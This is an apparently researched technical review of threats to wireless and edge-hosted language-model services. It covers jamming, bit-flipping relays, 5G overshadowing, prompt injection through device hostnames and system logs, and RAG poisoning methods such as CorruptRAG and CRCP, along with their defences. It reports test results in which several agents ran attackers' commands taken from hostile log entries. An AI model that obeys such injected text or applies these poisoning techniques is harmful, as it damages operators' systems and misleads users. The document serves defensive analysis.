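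Even an unencrypted web request normally travels over TCP, the protocol that puts internet data in order and requests missing pieces. TCP has its own 16-bit checksum, which should catch all but about one in 65,000 of the remaining random errors. At the same rate of jamming, an altered message would reach the server about once in 35 years, or about once in 50 days for small 5G blocks, which have a 16-bit checksum. Almost all of these messages would contain gibberish rather than a new instruction.

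With TLS, the prompt would not reach the model even then, because the server rejects altered records. 5G integrity protection, where the operator uses it, would reject the altered data earlier.

As for the last condition, a model might treat "do now" as a typing error and infer the intended meaning from the rest of the prompt, though this would vary between models and prompts. On an ordinary digital link, however, the model would almost never receive the altered text, because jamming delays or blocks the prompt. To change a word, an attacker would have to rewrite the traffic.

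### Analogue transmission and split models

The claim is more plausible for systems that let errors through, as one proposed system, over-the-air aggregation, does by design. It spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model across several base stations. After each mixture-of-experts layer, the main base station needs only the sum of the experts' results, so the other stations all transmit at the same time and their radio waves add up in the air. This saves time, but the main station receives an analogue sum with no bits to check, so any noise enters the model's calculations.

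Zhang, Jia and colleagues simulated the effect on Qwen3, a 30-billion-parameter open model, in *Logit-Aware MIMO AirComp* (2026). They added random noise to the sums and gave the model 500 school mathematics problems. It solved 72.9 per cent without noise, 72.4 per cent when the signal was 30 decibels stronger than the noise, 46.8 per cent when it was 20 decibels stronger, and about 28 per cent when signal and noise were equally strong.

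In a separate test with multiple-choice science questions, they simulated the radio equipment's errors in all 48 expert layers as the model wrote its answers. Their design, which protects the values that most affect the choice of the next token, scored 43.7 per cent at 30 decibels and 26.8 per cent at 20 decibels, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four options.

Small errors are harmless as long as they do not change which token has the highest score. If Γ is the gap between the two highest scores, the model picks the same token whenever every score changes by less than Γ/2. If "not" scores 10 and "now" scores 9, changes of less than half a point make no difference. Larger errors can change the token, and the model then generates the rest of its answer from the wrong word.

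These simulations used ordinary noise, but jamming would probably have a similar effect. According to Bogucka and colleagues, a jammer 20 decibels weaker than the signal hardly harms a digital 5G link. The analogue design could fail at about that level of jamming. Jamming could therefore change an answer in the analogue system, but an attacker who only adds noise could not choose which word changes.

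Wu and colleagues studied a split image-recognition network, ResNet-18, rather than a language model. They fitted a curve to its accuracy at each of several places where the network could be cut in two:

accuracy = A / (1 + e^(−τ(SINR − φ))) + b

A and b set the range of the curve, τ its steepness and φ its midpoint. For one cut, A is 0.86, τ is 0.38, φ is 6.98 and b is 0.09, so accuracy ranges from roughly 10 per cent, the result of guessing among ten kinds of picture, to 95 per cent. At the SINR in the worked example, accuracy is about 20 per cent.

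This curve and the rate formula describe different kinds of link. The rate formula gives the speed at which data can arrive without errors if the sender uses a good enough code. The curve applies when the data arrives damaged. A jammed digital link can slow down to keep the data intact, so counting both the slowdown and the damage in full overstates the effect of jamming.

### When the system accepts lost packets

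Other systems continue without missing data because waiting for it takes too long. In *HALO*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) divided language models among eight Raspberry Pi computers, which had to exchange results in every layer. A wired switch connected the computers, and software simulated a poor network, so the results are evidence about packet loss rather than jamming. The team first measured the time per token with TCP, which resends lost packets, and with UDP, which does not. With UDP, the computers waited 10 milliseconds for missing data and then continued without it.

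| Packets lost | Time per token with TCP | Time per token with UDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 s | 0.79 s |
| 1% | 1.53 s | 0.77 s |
| 2% | 2.07 s | 0.82 s |
| 5% | 3.98 s | 0.93 s |

At 5 per cent packet loss, a 300-token answer would take 20 minutes with TCP instead of four and a half. UDP avoids most of this delay, but the model then has to calculate with missing values.

To find out how much the missing values matter, Zheng and colleagues discarded intermediate results from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as it solved mathematics problems. The loss rate was 10 per cent, and the losses affected a quarter of the model's neuron groups. Accuracy fell from 71.6 per cent to 70.0 per cent when only the smallest values were lost, to 44.4 per cent when the losses were random, and to 24.4 per cent when they hit the largest values. An attacker would struggle to cause the worst case because encryption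 hides which packets carry the largest values.

HALO uses these differences to protect the answer. It predicts which parts of the model will matter least for the next layer and gives them to the computers with the worst connections. At loss rates of 1 to 5 per cent, this cut the average accuracy loss from 2.91 percentage points to 0.067. But HALO measures the connections before it starts and assumes they will hardly change while the model runs. A jammer that started later could disrupt the connections HALO had measured as reliable, which carry the most important values.

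### Answers that stop halfway

Xie and colleagues also suggest that well-timed interference could cut off or alter part of a streamed answer. Removing words from the middle is difficult for the same reasons as changing a prompt. TCP numbers the data it sends, so if a packet is lost, the receiver holds back later data until the missing piece arrives. The user sees the answer freeze and then catch up.

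*Eloquent* (2024) proposes shortening these pauses by having each new packet also repeat the tokens that the user's device has not yet confirmed, so the device can show them even if an earlier packet is missing. In simulations of ordinary network problems, this cut the share of time spent waiting by 71.0 per cent compared with the usual method of resending lost packets. It uses more data, but text is so compact that this hardly matters, at least while the pauses are short. The method does not help if the jammer blocks every packet.

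Cutting an answer short is easier. Suppose the assistant answers the painkiller question with "Yes, you can take it, but not if you have kidney problems". If the stream stops after the first comma, the user gets only the go-ahead, which a voice assistant would already have said aloud.

An attacker who wanted to turn an answer into misleading advice by cutting it short would have to stop the stream at the right word. TLS hides the words, and packet sizes rarely reveal when a particular word is being sent. An attacker near the user could jam many answers at random and occasionally leave a misleading fragment, but could not reliably choose what the fragment advised.

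The app can also detect a cut-off answer, because an orderly TLS connection ends with a closing message and streaming formats for chatbots normally mark the end of an answer. If neither arrives, the app should label the answer as incomplete and fetch the rest when the connection returns. Meanwhile, the server may have finished the answer and saved it in the conversation history. Unless the app resolves the difference, the model will treat a warning in the missing part as already given, even though the user never saw it. The operator could also instruct the model to give warnings before telling users that they can do something, which also protects against ordinary dropped connections.

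### What the defences cost

Higher power is the main defence that Xie and colleagues list, though they acknowledge that it uses a lot of energy. In the worked example, raising the device's power tenfold to 2.3 watts would increase the rate from 1.5 to 4.3 megabits per second, but each bit would take three and a half times as much energy. An attacker with a 10-watt jammer could cancel the gain. Restoring the original 19.7 megabits per second would take more than 100 kilowatts of transmit power. Stronger signals are also easier to intercept, and they interfere with neighbouring cells.

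Xie and colleagues also list faster processors and dummy computing as protection against jamming, but neither addresses interference on a radio link. A faster processor could make up a little lost time, but not the 22 seconds the split model in the example spends transmitting.

Wider channels help more. Michaelides and colleagues simulated a small 5G network whose phones were each receiving 20 megabits per second, and placed 12 jammers in it:

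| Channel | Packets lost, 32-milliwatt jammers | Packets lost, 1-watt jammers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 MHz wide, at 2.3 GHz | About 45% | Nearly 100% |
| 50 MHz wide, at 2.3 GHz | About 20% | Nearly 100% |
| 50 MHz wide, at 26 GHz | About 10% | Nearly 100% |
| 400 MHz wide, at 26 GHz | 0% | About 20% |

A wide channel forces the jammer to spread its power more thinly and gives the network spare capacity. Signals at 26 gigahertz also fade quickly with distance, which weakens a distant jammer but also the network's own signal, so the operator has to build smaller cells. Michaelides and colleagues recommend these frequencies for enclosed sites where guards can keep attackers away, and wide channels at lower frequencies for larger areas.

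A base station can also counter jamming by using more robust modulation. Bogucka and colleagues wrote a program that detects an unusual number of failed blocks and then switches the affected phone to a very robust modulation. The round-trip time for 95 per cent of messages fell from 80 to about 53 milliseconds under constant jamming, and from about 200 to 56 under on-off jamming. Robust modulation takes up more of the cell's capacity, a little more for a text conversation and much more for split inference, so the base station can serve fewer people at once.

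Frequency hopping moves the connection before the jammer can catch up. Tech Briefs describes a version that repeatedly hands a 5G phone over from one frequency to another, using ordinary equipment. During a video call, the average round trip was about 128 milliseconds and fewer than 0.01 per cent of packets were lost. The operator needs spare frequencies, and the longer round trips would slow split inference. Hopping also works only if the attacker cannot find out the next frequency, and in the experiment by Alaimo and colleagues the compromised phone revealed it.

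A base station with several antennas can instead reduce its sensitivity in the jammer's direction. Zumegen, Jain and Bharadia built BeamArmor, which does this in real time. It does not require the phone to transmit at higher power, but it needs extra antennas and processing. It would also have trouble with a jammer in the same direction as the user.

Another option is to send less data. *WISV* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts a small model on the device to draft several tokens at a time and a larger one on the edge server to check them. Sending a token's number takes 17 bits with Llama's vocabulary, while sending the small model's hidden state for that token takes 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits. One version sends only the numbers at first, then the hidden states for tokens on which the two models disagree, which requires an extra round trip.

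A jammer could also make WISV's answers slightly worse without corrupting any bits, by degrading the connection. When the connection is poor, the server accepts more of the small model's doubtful tokens to avoid further exchanges. In simulations with mathematics problems, WISV scored 82.8 per cent on a good connection and 79.6 per cent on a poor one at the setting Liu and colleagues chose, compared with 80.4 per cent for the larger model alone. At a more permissive setting, accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points on a poor connection but stayed steady on a good one.

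The last resort is a model that runs entirely on the device. In the simulations by Wu and colleagues, this was the only option whose delay did not increase with the jammer's power. Unlike their image classifier, a large language model is too big to run on a phone, so the user would get a smaller one that makes more mistakes. The smaller model would also use the phone's memory and battery, and it could not search documents stored on the server.

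Automatic fallback also gives an attacker a reason to jam. A jammer could force an assistant onto its smaller, weaker model, which may be easier to mislead, just as a rogue base station can force a phone from 5G to 4G. The app should therefore tell the user when it switches models, and should not let the smaller model approve payments or take other actions that normally need the larger one.

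## Prompt injection over a wireless link

In prompt injection, the attacker writes text that reaches the model, usually as instructions. A jammer, by contrast, adds noise and has almost no control over which words the model receives. Xie and colleagues also include "polarity poisoning", biased text that skews the model's answers without giving it an instruction.

In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions, whereas in indirect injection the attacker puts them in material that the service will fetch for somebody else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which used GPT-4. When a user opened the chat sidebar next to a web page, text on the page could influence the assistant even if the user couldn't see that text. E-mails, social media posts, shared code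 and images can carry instructions in the same way.

### Why a model follows text it should only read

A well-written database program keeps commands and data apart. The programmer sends the command with a placeholder, and the database treats whatever fills the placeholder as a value, even if it looks like a command. A language model has no such separation, because instructions, question and fetched documents all reach it as one sequence of tokens.

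Services mark where each part of the model's input begins, and developers train models to give the operator's part priority. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned from examples to respect them, so it sometimes fails to. Developers also cannot train a model to ignore every instruction in a document, because a user who asks for help with the steps in a manual wants the model to follow the manual. Greshake and colleagues compare processing untrusted text to running untrusted code.

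Prompt injection over a wireless link covers two attacks that need different defences. In the first, an attacker between the phone and the server changes the prompt in transit. In the second, the prompt arrives unchanged, but the model also reads hostile text from a web page, a device name or a log.

### Changing a prompt on its way

To change a prompt in transit, an attacker has to be on its path and get around TLS. That is possible if the app doesn't use TLS or if the attacker controls one end of the encrypted connection. Attacks at either end depend little on the wireless link. A malicious browser extension on the phone could edit the prompt before the browser encrypts it, or an attacker could take over the gateway that decrypts traffic for the model's server.

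Without TLS, traffic on the wireless link has only the link's own protection, and 4G does not protect the integrity of user data. Rupprecht, Kohls and colleagues exploited this weakness in an attack called aLTEr, described in *Breaking LTE on Layer Two* (2019). They put a relay between a phone and a commercial 4G network. The relay acted as a base station to the phone and as a phone to the network. It forwarded the encrypted messages and could change them without having the key.

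Like the 5G ciphers, the 4G cipher combines the message m with a secret stream k. The encrypted message is c = m ⊕ k, where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. An attacker who knows m and wants the network to receive m′ instead sends c ⊕ m ⊕ m′, which decrypts to:

(c ⊕ m ⊕ m′) ⊕ k = m′

Suppose the attacker wants to turn "not" into "now". Only the last letter has to change:

| Step | Bits |
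|---|---|
| The letter "t" | 01110100 |
| Secret stream | 10110010 |
| Encrypted letter | 11000110 |
| Encrypted letter after the attacker flips the last two bits | 11000101 |
| What the network decrypts | 01110111, which is "w" |

Unlike a jammer, this attacker chooses which bits to change and can adjust another part of the packet so that its checksum still matches. But the new text must be the same length as the old, and the attacker must know the original wording and its position, so it is hard to edit a question the attacker hasn't seen.

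Rupprecht and colleagues targeted the request a phone sends to a DNS server to look up a website's numerical address. The DNS server's own address is often known, which makes it easier to guess. They changed it so that the request went to their own server, which then sent the phone to a site of their choosing. They demonstrated this in a laboratory with a web page. A chatbot app without TLS would have the same weakness, and redirecting it would be much more useful to an attacker than flipping letters in a prompt. The attacker's server could read the whole prompt, rewrite it at any length, forward it to the real service and edit the answer. The certificate check in TLS would prevent this.

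5G's optional integrity protection for user data can close this gap. The first version of the standard let phones limit this protection to 64 kilobits per second, but later versions require phones to support it at full speed. The old limit was too slow for video, but a 2-kilobyte prompt takes a quarter of a second to send at that rate. Even early 5G could therefore have protected a text service if the operator gave the service its own data session.

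### False messages on 5G

More recent attacks insert false messages into genuine 5G connections. In *SNI5GECT* (2025), Luo, Garbelini and colleagues eavesdropped while a phone was connecting to a base station and sent the phone false messages at chosen moments, without running a rogue base station. Some of the messages crashed the phone's modem or moved the phone to 4G.

In *5Gone*, Erni, Kotuliak and colleagues (2026) attacked signals sent in the opposite direction, from phone to base station. The attacker reads the base station's scheduling messages in order to transmit at the same time and on the same frequencies as the phone, but with a slightly stronger signal, so the base station decodes the attacker's message instead. This technique, called uplink overshadowing, only requires overpowering a phone's signal. Earlier experiments on 4G suggest it can work from nearly 4 kilometres away.

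The attack must be fast because a 5G phone may have less than 500 microseconds between receiving permission to transmit and transmitting. Erni and colleagues needed 363 microseconds on average, using a desktop computer and a software radio. In that test, the attack failed once in a phone's 1,151 attempts to connect.

In the laboratory, the researchers could keep all seven phone models they tried off a cell, or push them down to 4G. They also tested some attacks on an operator's public network, with its permission and on their own phones. There they collected the phones' encrypted subscriber identities, which an attacker can use to recognise the same subscriber later. One attack left a phone without mobile service for more than 17 hours.

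None of these attacks changed user data. They work while the phone is connecting, before encryption and integrity protection begin. At that stage the base station accepts a message whose authentication code is all zeros. *Breaking 5G on The Lower Layer* (Shanto, Karim and Bertino, 2026) describes attacks that used the same gap to make phones lose their connections and waste battery power.

Overshadowing would be a poor way to alter an encrypted prompt, even on a network without integrity protection. The attacker has to transmit at the same time as the phone, so it cannot see the encrypted bits before choosing which to flip. Any packet it forges without the key decrypts to gibberish. The relay in aLTEr avoided this problem because it received each packet before passing it on. If the network used neither encryption nor integrity protection, an attacker could in principle overshadow a packet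 with its own, but would have to match the original's sequence numbers and timing.

The downgrade to 4G is probably more useful to an attacker, because a relay like the one in aLTEr could then take over. Both attacks would have to work, and TLS would still stop the relay attack. None of these radio experiments involved a language model.

### What an altered question does to the answer

In *Injecting Falsehoods*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an attacker can alter a question. They assumed that the attacker already controlled something the question passes through, such as a browser extension, and could add text to the question but not change the answer. They did not intercept any network traffic.

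The team asked seven models to answer 1,000 questions from each of three general-knowledge collections from memory. For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered correctly and altered them by adding an instruction to answer wrongly, a false statement about the subject, or an unrelated statement. The last two contain no instruction, so they stretch the usual definition of prompt injection.

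The table shows how often each model then gave a wrong answer, averaged over the three collections:

| Model | Told to answer wrongly | Given a false fact | Given an unrelated fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 17.2% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.3% | 30.3% | 17.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.5% | 23.7% | 33.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 75.7% | 64.9% | 38.8% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 36.4% | 43.8% | 24.5% |
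| Mistral 7B | 45.0% | 50.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 50.3% | 69.6% | 30.3% |
| Average | 55.3% | 42.9% | 26.3% |

Fastowski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mini did so badly in the first test because its training made it good at following instructions. But following the added sentence was arguably correct in that test, because the sentence was part of the user's message and the model could not detect that the user hadn't written it. Better separation of instructions from data would not help here, because the attacker's words arrive where the user's instructions belong.

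The false facts are a fairer test of the models. GPT-4o mostly answered from what it had learned in training, while Phi-3.5 mini, which is small enough to fit easily on an edge server, accepted the falsehood more than two-thirds of the time. Size is not the only factor, since Llama 3 8B did far better than the larger and older Llama 2 13B. All seven models are now old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how current ones would perform.

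The figures for unrelated facts are probably too high. The team selected the questions with the models' randomness switched off, then ran the attacks with it switched on. They also told the models to answer in one to three words during the attacks. Some of the wrong answers may come from these changes rather than the added sentence.

Altered questions tended to make the models less certain of their answers, so Fastowski and colleagues trained classifiers on three measures of the answer's token probabilities to try to detect attacks. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random attacked answer as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing scores 50 per cent. Classifiers trained for one type of attack averaged 95, 87 and 89 per cent, but a general classifier averaged 59 per cent.

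The last figure matters most because a real service would not know which attack to expect. Fastowski and colleagues acknowledge that even the good scores may partly reflect the classifiers' ability to spot wrong answers, since every normal answer in the test was correct. An attacker who also controlled the path back to the user could remove the warning.

### Hostile text over an intact link

Instructions planted on a web page work equally well whether the user's prompt travels over 5G, Wi-Fi or a cable, and running the model at the edge makes no difference.

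Prompt injection through text from wireless devices is more specific to these networks. A device that joins a Wi-Fi network usually announces a hostname, which its owner can often change. If a language model helps manage the network, that hostname may end up in the model's prompt. An attacker could then use the hostname to send the model instructions by radio without breaking any protection.

Mahmood, Peddinti and colleagues (2026), in *What's on My Network?*, built a version of Llama 3.1 8B that identifies a device's manufacturer from its hostname, hardware address, network traffic and any label a user has given it. One purpose is to help people find hidden cameras in rented accommodation, where the camera's owner has a reason to lie. In the paper's examples, the model resisted a label that told it to ignore all other information and call the device a smart plug. The paper doesn't report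 how often such instructions succeed, so it is unclear how reliably the model resists them.

Giving the model false information worked better than giving it instructions. When Mahmood and colleagues falsified one piece of information at a time, a false hostname changed 28.0 per cent of the model's predictions, a false user label changed 46.3 per cent, and false broadcasts about the device's services changed 61.7 per cent. These attacks are spoofing, which also fools ordinary software, rather than prompt injection. Both kinds of attack do limited damage here because the model can only name a manufacturer.

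An agent that can change the network's settings could do much more harm. Gajjar and Shah (2026) argue in *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* that language models should run the controllers that manage base stations. They also warn that an attacker could hide an instruction, such as to give one device all the bandwidth, in a phone's crash report or a system log. They did not test the attack in this position paper.

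In an unrelated project, *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested prompt injection through logs on agents that manage cloud computers. Many programs copy whatever input caused an error into their logs, so an ordinary user can get text into a log by triggering an error. Shah wrote 32 hostile log entries and similar records, most of them disguised as routine repair advice, and gave each one to each of eight models five times. The agents could read the logs and issue commands, which the test software intercepted before they ran.

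| Model | Issued the attacker's exact command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued the attacker's exact command when told only to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
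| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

GPT-4o followed an entry in all five attempts when it cited a made-up company procedure, but in none of five when it openly announced an override. Devstral 2's stated reason for one command was that the logs contained the solution.

Llama's results under attack partly reflect a general tendency to act, since it also issued dangerous commands in 44 per cent of trials with harmless logs. Giving it these powers would be risky even without an attacker. GPT-4o issued dangerous commands in 2 per cent of trials with harmless logs and 62.5 per cent under attack, so the attack's effect on it is much clearer.

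A model can recognise an attack and still act unsafely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the attacker's command and recognised the attack in 72 per cent of trials, but it still issued other dangerous commands in nearly a fifth of them. Gemini once removed a suspicious web address from a command and then issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

These results make Gajjar and Shah's warning more believable, but they do not measure the risk to mobile networks. A telecoms agent would read different logs and probably have narrower powers. Shah describes the results as an upper limit for agents with more restricted tools.

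### Defences that match the attack

TLS is the best protection against changes in transit, provided the app does not fall back to plain HTTP. 5G integrity protection is a useful second barrier. Erni and colleagues suggest that the phone and the base station later compare records of the messages they exchanged, to expose attacks on connection set-up. None of these measures helps if malicious software changes the prompt before the phone encrypts it.

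For hostile text, the cheapest defence is to tell the model what it may do. In LogJack, adding an instruction to report findings without carrying out repairs reduced the attacker's success to below 2 per cent for every model except Llama. This is a large improvement for one sentence, but it relies on the model obeying the operator over the log, which is the very thing the attacker is trying to prevent. A low failure rate may also be too high when the attacker can keep trying. Claude Opus 4.6 failed once in 160 trials under this instruction. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be:

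1 − (159/160)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 47%

Of the 32 hostile entries, Microsoft's filter caught one, Google's caught none, and an open-source filter caught one but also flagged a harmless entry. Amazon's does not check text that an agent's tools return. The filters did catch the same instructions when Shah removed the surrounding log text, so they seem to depend on an attack looking typical. Operators should test a filter built for chat messages on base-station logs before relying on it there. Shah also cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which attacks designed around particular defences defeated all eight defences tested.

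Limiting what the agent can do is more dependable, because it does not require the model to recognise malicious instructions. An agent that has no tool for changing settings cannot change them, even if it tries to follow an instruction injected into a log. Shah recommends restricting agents in this way, requiring human approval for changes and using a separate program to block dangerous commands, but did not test a complete system with these limits. Gajjar and Shah propose a similar approach for mobile networks, in which software would treat each of the agent's outputs as a proposal, check it against fixed rules and try it on a simulated network before applying it.

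Limiting a model's permissions does not protect its answers. A painkiller assistant with no tools beyond web search can still repeat bad advice from a hostile page. A network agent that can only write reports can still recommend the attacker's command to an engineer, who may trust it and run it. Restricting the form of the output helps where the task allows it, as with the model that can only name a manufacturer, but this doesn't suit a chatbot, which has to write freely.

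### Why privacy methods do not stop injected instructions

Xie and colleagues recommend two other countermeasures to prompt injection, RAPT and differentially private decoding, and list reduced accuracy as their drawback. The bigger problem is that both methods were designed to protect privacy, not to stop a model from following hostile instructions.

*Privacy-Preserving Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Large Language Model Services* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2023) introduces RAPT, which lets people customise a commercial model with private text while hiding that text from eavesdroppers and the provider. Software on the user's device represents each word as a list of numbers, adds random noise to the list, and replaces the word with the one whose list is closest to the result. With an earlier version of this method, "I would like to eat a burger" became "It rogate calhoun to drive 25 pulitzer".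 RAPT preserves more of the meaning by changing only certain types of word and replacing nouns with nouns, verbs with verbs and so on. It also trains the model to cope with the altered text.

The underlying privacy guarantee limits how much anyone can learn about the original from the replacement. If M is the replacement process, then for any two possible originals x and x′ and any result y:

P[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(η·d(x, x′)) × P[M(x′) = y]

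Here d is the distance between x and x′, and a smaller η means more noise and more privacy. When x and x′ are close in meaning, an eavesdropper who sees y can hardly tell which one the user wrote.

RAPT adds noise to the user's text on the device, before sending it. An on-path attacker adds instructions after that step, and a hostile web page enters at the server, so RAPT does not scramble either one. The operator could scramble fetched pages in the same way, which might spoil some hostile instructions by chance, but it would also spoil the information the user wanted. RAPT would fit better in Xie and colleagues' list of defences against eavesdropping.

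Majmudar, Dupuy and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Decoding in Large Language Models*, wanted to protect people whose data a model had memorised during training. Their method changes the probabilities from which the service draws each token:

q′ = λq + (1 − λ)u

Here q is the model's own probability distribution, and u gives every token the same probability. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to q. At λ = 0.7, the service in effect picks a token completely at random three times in ten. But if an injected instruction has raised a harmful token's probability in q to 90 per cent, the service still picks that token 63 per cent of the time, far more often than any other.

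The privacy guarantee for T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens is:

ε = T × ln[(1 + (V − 1)λ) / (1 − λ)]

Changing one item in the training data can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε. The mixing imposes this limit whatever makes the model's probabilities change, so it also applies to an injected instruction. But with λ = 0.7 and the 150,000-token vocabulary that Majmudar and colleagues used, the limit for a single token is a factor of about 350,000, which would do little to hinder an attacker.

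Even at that setting, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by more than 40 per cent in tests on a model with about 2 billion parameters. The random tokens would break some of the attacker's longer commands, but they would also break the advice about the painkiller.

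## Prompt poisoning of edge data stores

An attacker who changes prompts in transit has to change each one separately. If hostile text gets into one of the service's own data stores, the service adds it to later prompts without further action by the attacker.

### Three meanings of one term

Xie and colleagues use "prompt poisoning" to mean malicious content in training data and in the document collections a service searches. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) treats the term as another name for prompt injection. *System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025) studies corruption of the operator's standing instructions.

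Training data, document collections and system prompts all outlast a single request, whereas an injected prompt may not. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise describes poisoned content as persisting across queries or sessions. Persistence is a useful test for operators because it determines what they need to clean up. One of a service's stores is poisoned if the service still passes hostile text to the model, or still repeats an answer based on it, after the attacker has left and someone has removed the text from where the attacker first put it.

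| Case | Does it outlast the original source? | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads a hostile web page once | No | Prompt injection |
| The service saves the same page in its local search index | Yes | Prompt poisoning |
| The assistant fetches the live page again for every user | No | Repeated prompt injection |
| An attacker changes the system prompt in one request on its way to the server | No | Prompt injection |
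| An attacker changes the copy of the system prompt on the server | Yes | Prompt poisoning |
| Text from the page stays in a conversation's history | Yes, until the conversation ends | Poisoning of one conversation |

A saved page that contains instructions is both a poisoning attack and an injection attack, since poisoning describes how the text reaches the model and injection describes what it does there. Many poisoned documents contain only a false statement and no instructions.

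### How a poisoned document reaches the answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a model use documents that were not in its training data. It works in three steps:

1. Software converts every document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and picks the documents whose embeddings are most similar to it, often the top five.
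3. The service puts those documents in the prompt, and the model writes an answer based on them.

A common measure of similarity between a question q and a document d is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

A poisoned document has to rank highly in step 2 and then get the model to give a false answer in step 3. Most later work builds on PoisonedRAG, an attack by Zou and colleagues that uses a separate part of the document for each task. According to *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026), one part repeats the question or contains text optimised to match it, and the other presents the false answer as an established fact. A document targeting the painkiller assistant would repeat the question about blood-pressure tablets and follow it with a confident paragraph of wrong advice.

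Poisoned text can rank highly in a search without changing the model's answer. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested an older attack that optimises random text purely for similarity. The search retrieved this text at least 99 per cent of the time, but the models gave the attacker's answer in no more than 10 per cent of tests.

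Munir and colleagues report that the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with five poisoned documents per question, but in their own tests it succeeded 64 to 87 per cent of the time. Five poisoned documents can outnumber the genuine ones. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues examined 50 ordinary questions, most had fewer than three relevant documents among the five retrieved.

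### When one document is enough

Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed CorruptRAG, an attack that uses a single document. The attacker writes in it that the genuine documents are outdated and presents the false answer as the latest information, rather than trying to outnumber the genuine documents. They need to know the question and its correct answer, but do not need access to the models or the existing documents.

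The researchers tested the attack on 100 questions from each of three standard collections, with four OpenAI models and five retrieved documents. It succeeded in 84 to 98 per cent of tests, compared with 48 to 83 per cent for a single PoisonedRAG document. Rewording the question before the search lowered success only from 97 to 91 per cent in one test.

A language model used to detect prompt injection caught 95 per cent of documents that openly told the answering model what to say, but only 10 per cent of CorruptRAG's, and it wrongly flagged a fifth of clean documents. Answering models also have trouble rejecting false facts. In tests by Watson and colleagues, which had models fill in industrial documents, GPT-4o accepted falsified information in every trial but followed only 30 per cent of instructions to override its task.

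Retrieving more documents may help against simpler attacks. Munir and colleagues found that when the system retrieved 50 documents, PoisonedRAG attacks using one poisoned document never succeeded, while those using five succeeded 66 per cent of the time. CorruptRAG, however, worked about as well with 30 retrieved documents as with five.

### Chunking, reranking and keyword search

Many early experiments used simpler search systems than real services do. A real service usually cuts documents into short chunks and searches those. It may then use a reranker, a second model that reads the question and each candidate chunk together and keeps the chunks that answer it best. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested four attacks with and without these steps, using six language models and three collections of questions:

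| Attack | Success with a simple search | Success with chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| RAG Paradox | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| CRCP, the researchers' own attack | 90–96% | 89–96% |

Chunking can separate the part of a document that matches the question from the part that contains the false answer. With chunks of 128 characters, the best-matching chunk of a typical PoisonedRAG document kept only about a third of the whole document's similarity to the question. CRCP avoids this by making each passage relevant and persuasive on its own. In its main version, the attacker also practises on an open reranker similar to the one the service uses.

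Nie and colleagues count an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears, even alongside the correct one. In a PoisonedRAG attack with a simple search, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer to 88 per cent of one set of questions and the correct answer to 33 per cent, so at least a fifth of its responses contained both. Nie and colleagues did not test CorruptRAG, whose documents are only a few sentences long and so might survive chunking intact.

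Keyword search is another obstacle. Hybrid retrieval combines the similarity of the embeddings, v, with a keyword score, b, that rewards documents for containing the question's words:

score = αv + (1 − α)b

Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested this on 67,941 posts from a computer-security forum. Each attack used a harmless-looking document and a malicious one, and both had to appear in the top five results. With embeddings alone, 19 of 50 attacks (38 per cent) achieved this "co-retrieval". With hybrid retrieval, none did. Optimising the documents' embeddings had not given them the right keywords.

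The drop from 38 per cent to zero overstates the defence's benefit. Thornton also required the documents to stay out of the results for most harmless questions, and only 6 per cent of the attacks met both conditions even without the defence. In a smaller test with 2,000 posts, Thornton optimised the documents for both embeddings and keywords, which raised co-retrieval to 100 per cent and overall success to between 20 and 44 per cent. Documents made with PoisonedRAG or CorruptRAG can copy the question word for word, so a keyword search might even favour them.

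Thornton recommends setting α to 0.5 or less, but the results support a higher value. An α of 0.7 also blocked all 50 original attacks, and it limited the improved attack's success rate to 20 per cent, compared with 36 per cent at 0.5 and 44 per cent at 0.3.

Hybrid retrieval made no difference on a sample of Wikipedia articles, where all 25 attacks achieved co-retrieval under every setting. Thornton counts these attacks as failures because their documents also turned up in answers to harmless questions. This makes the documents easier to notice, but they could mislead more people until someone notices them.

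### Corrupted system prompts

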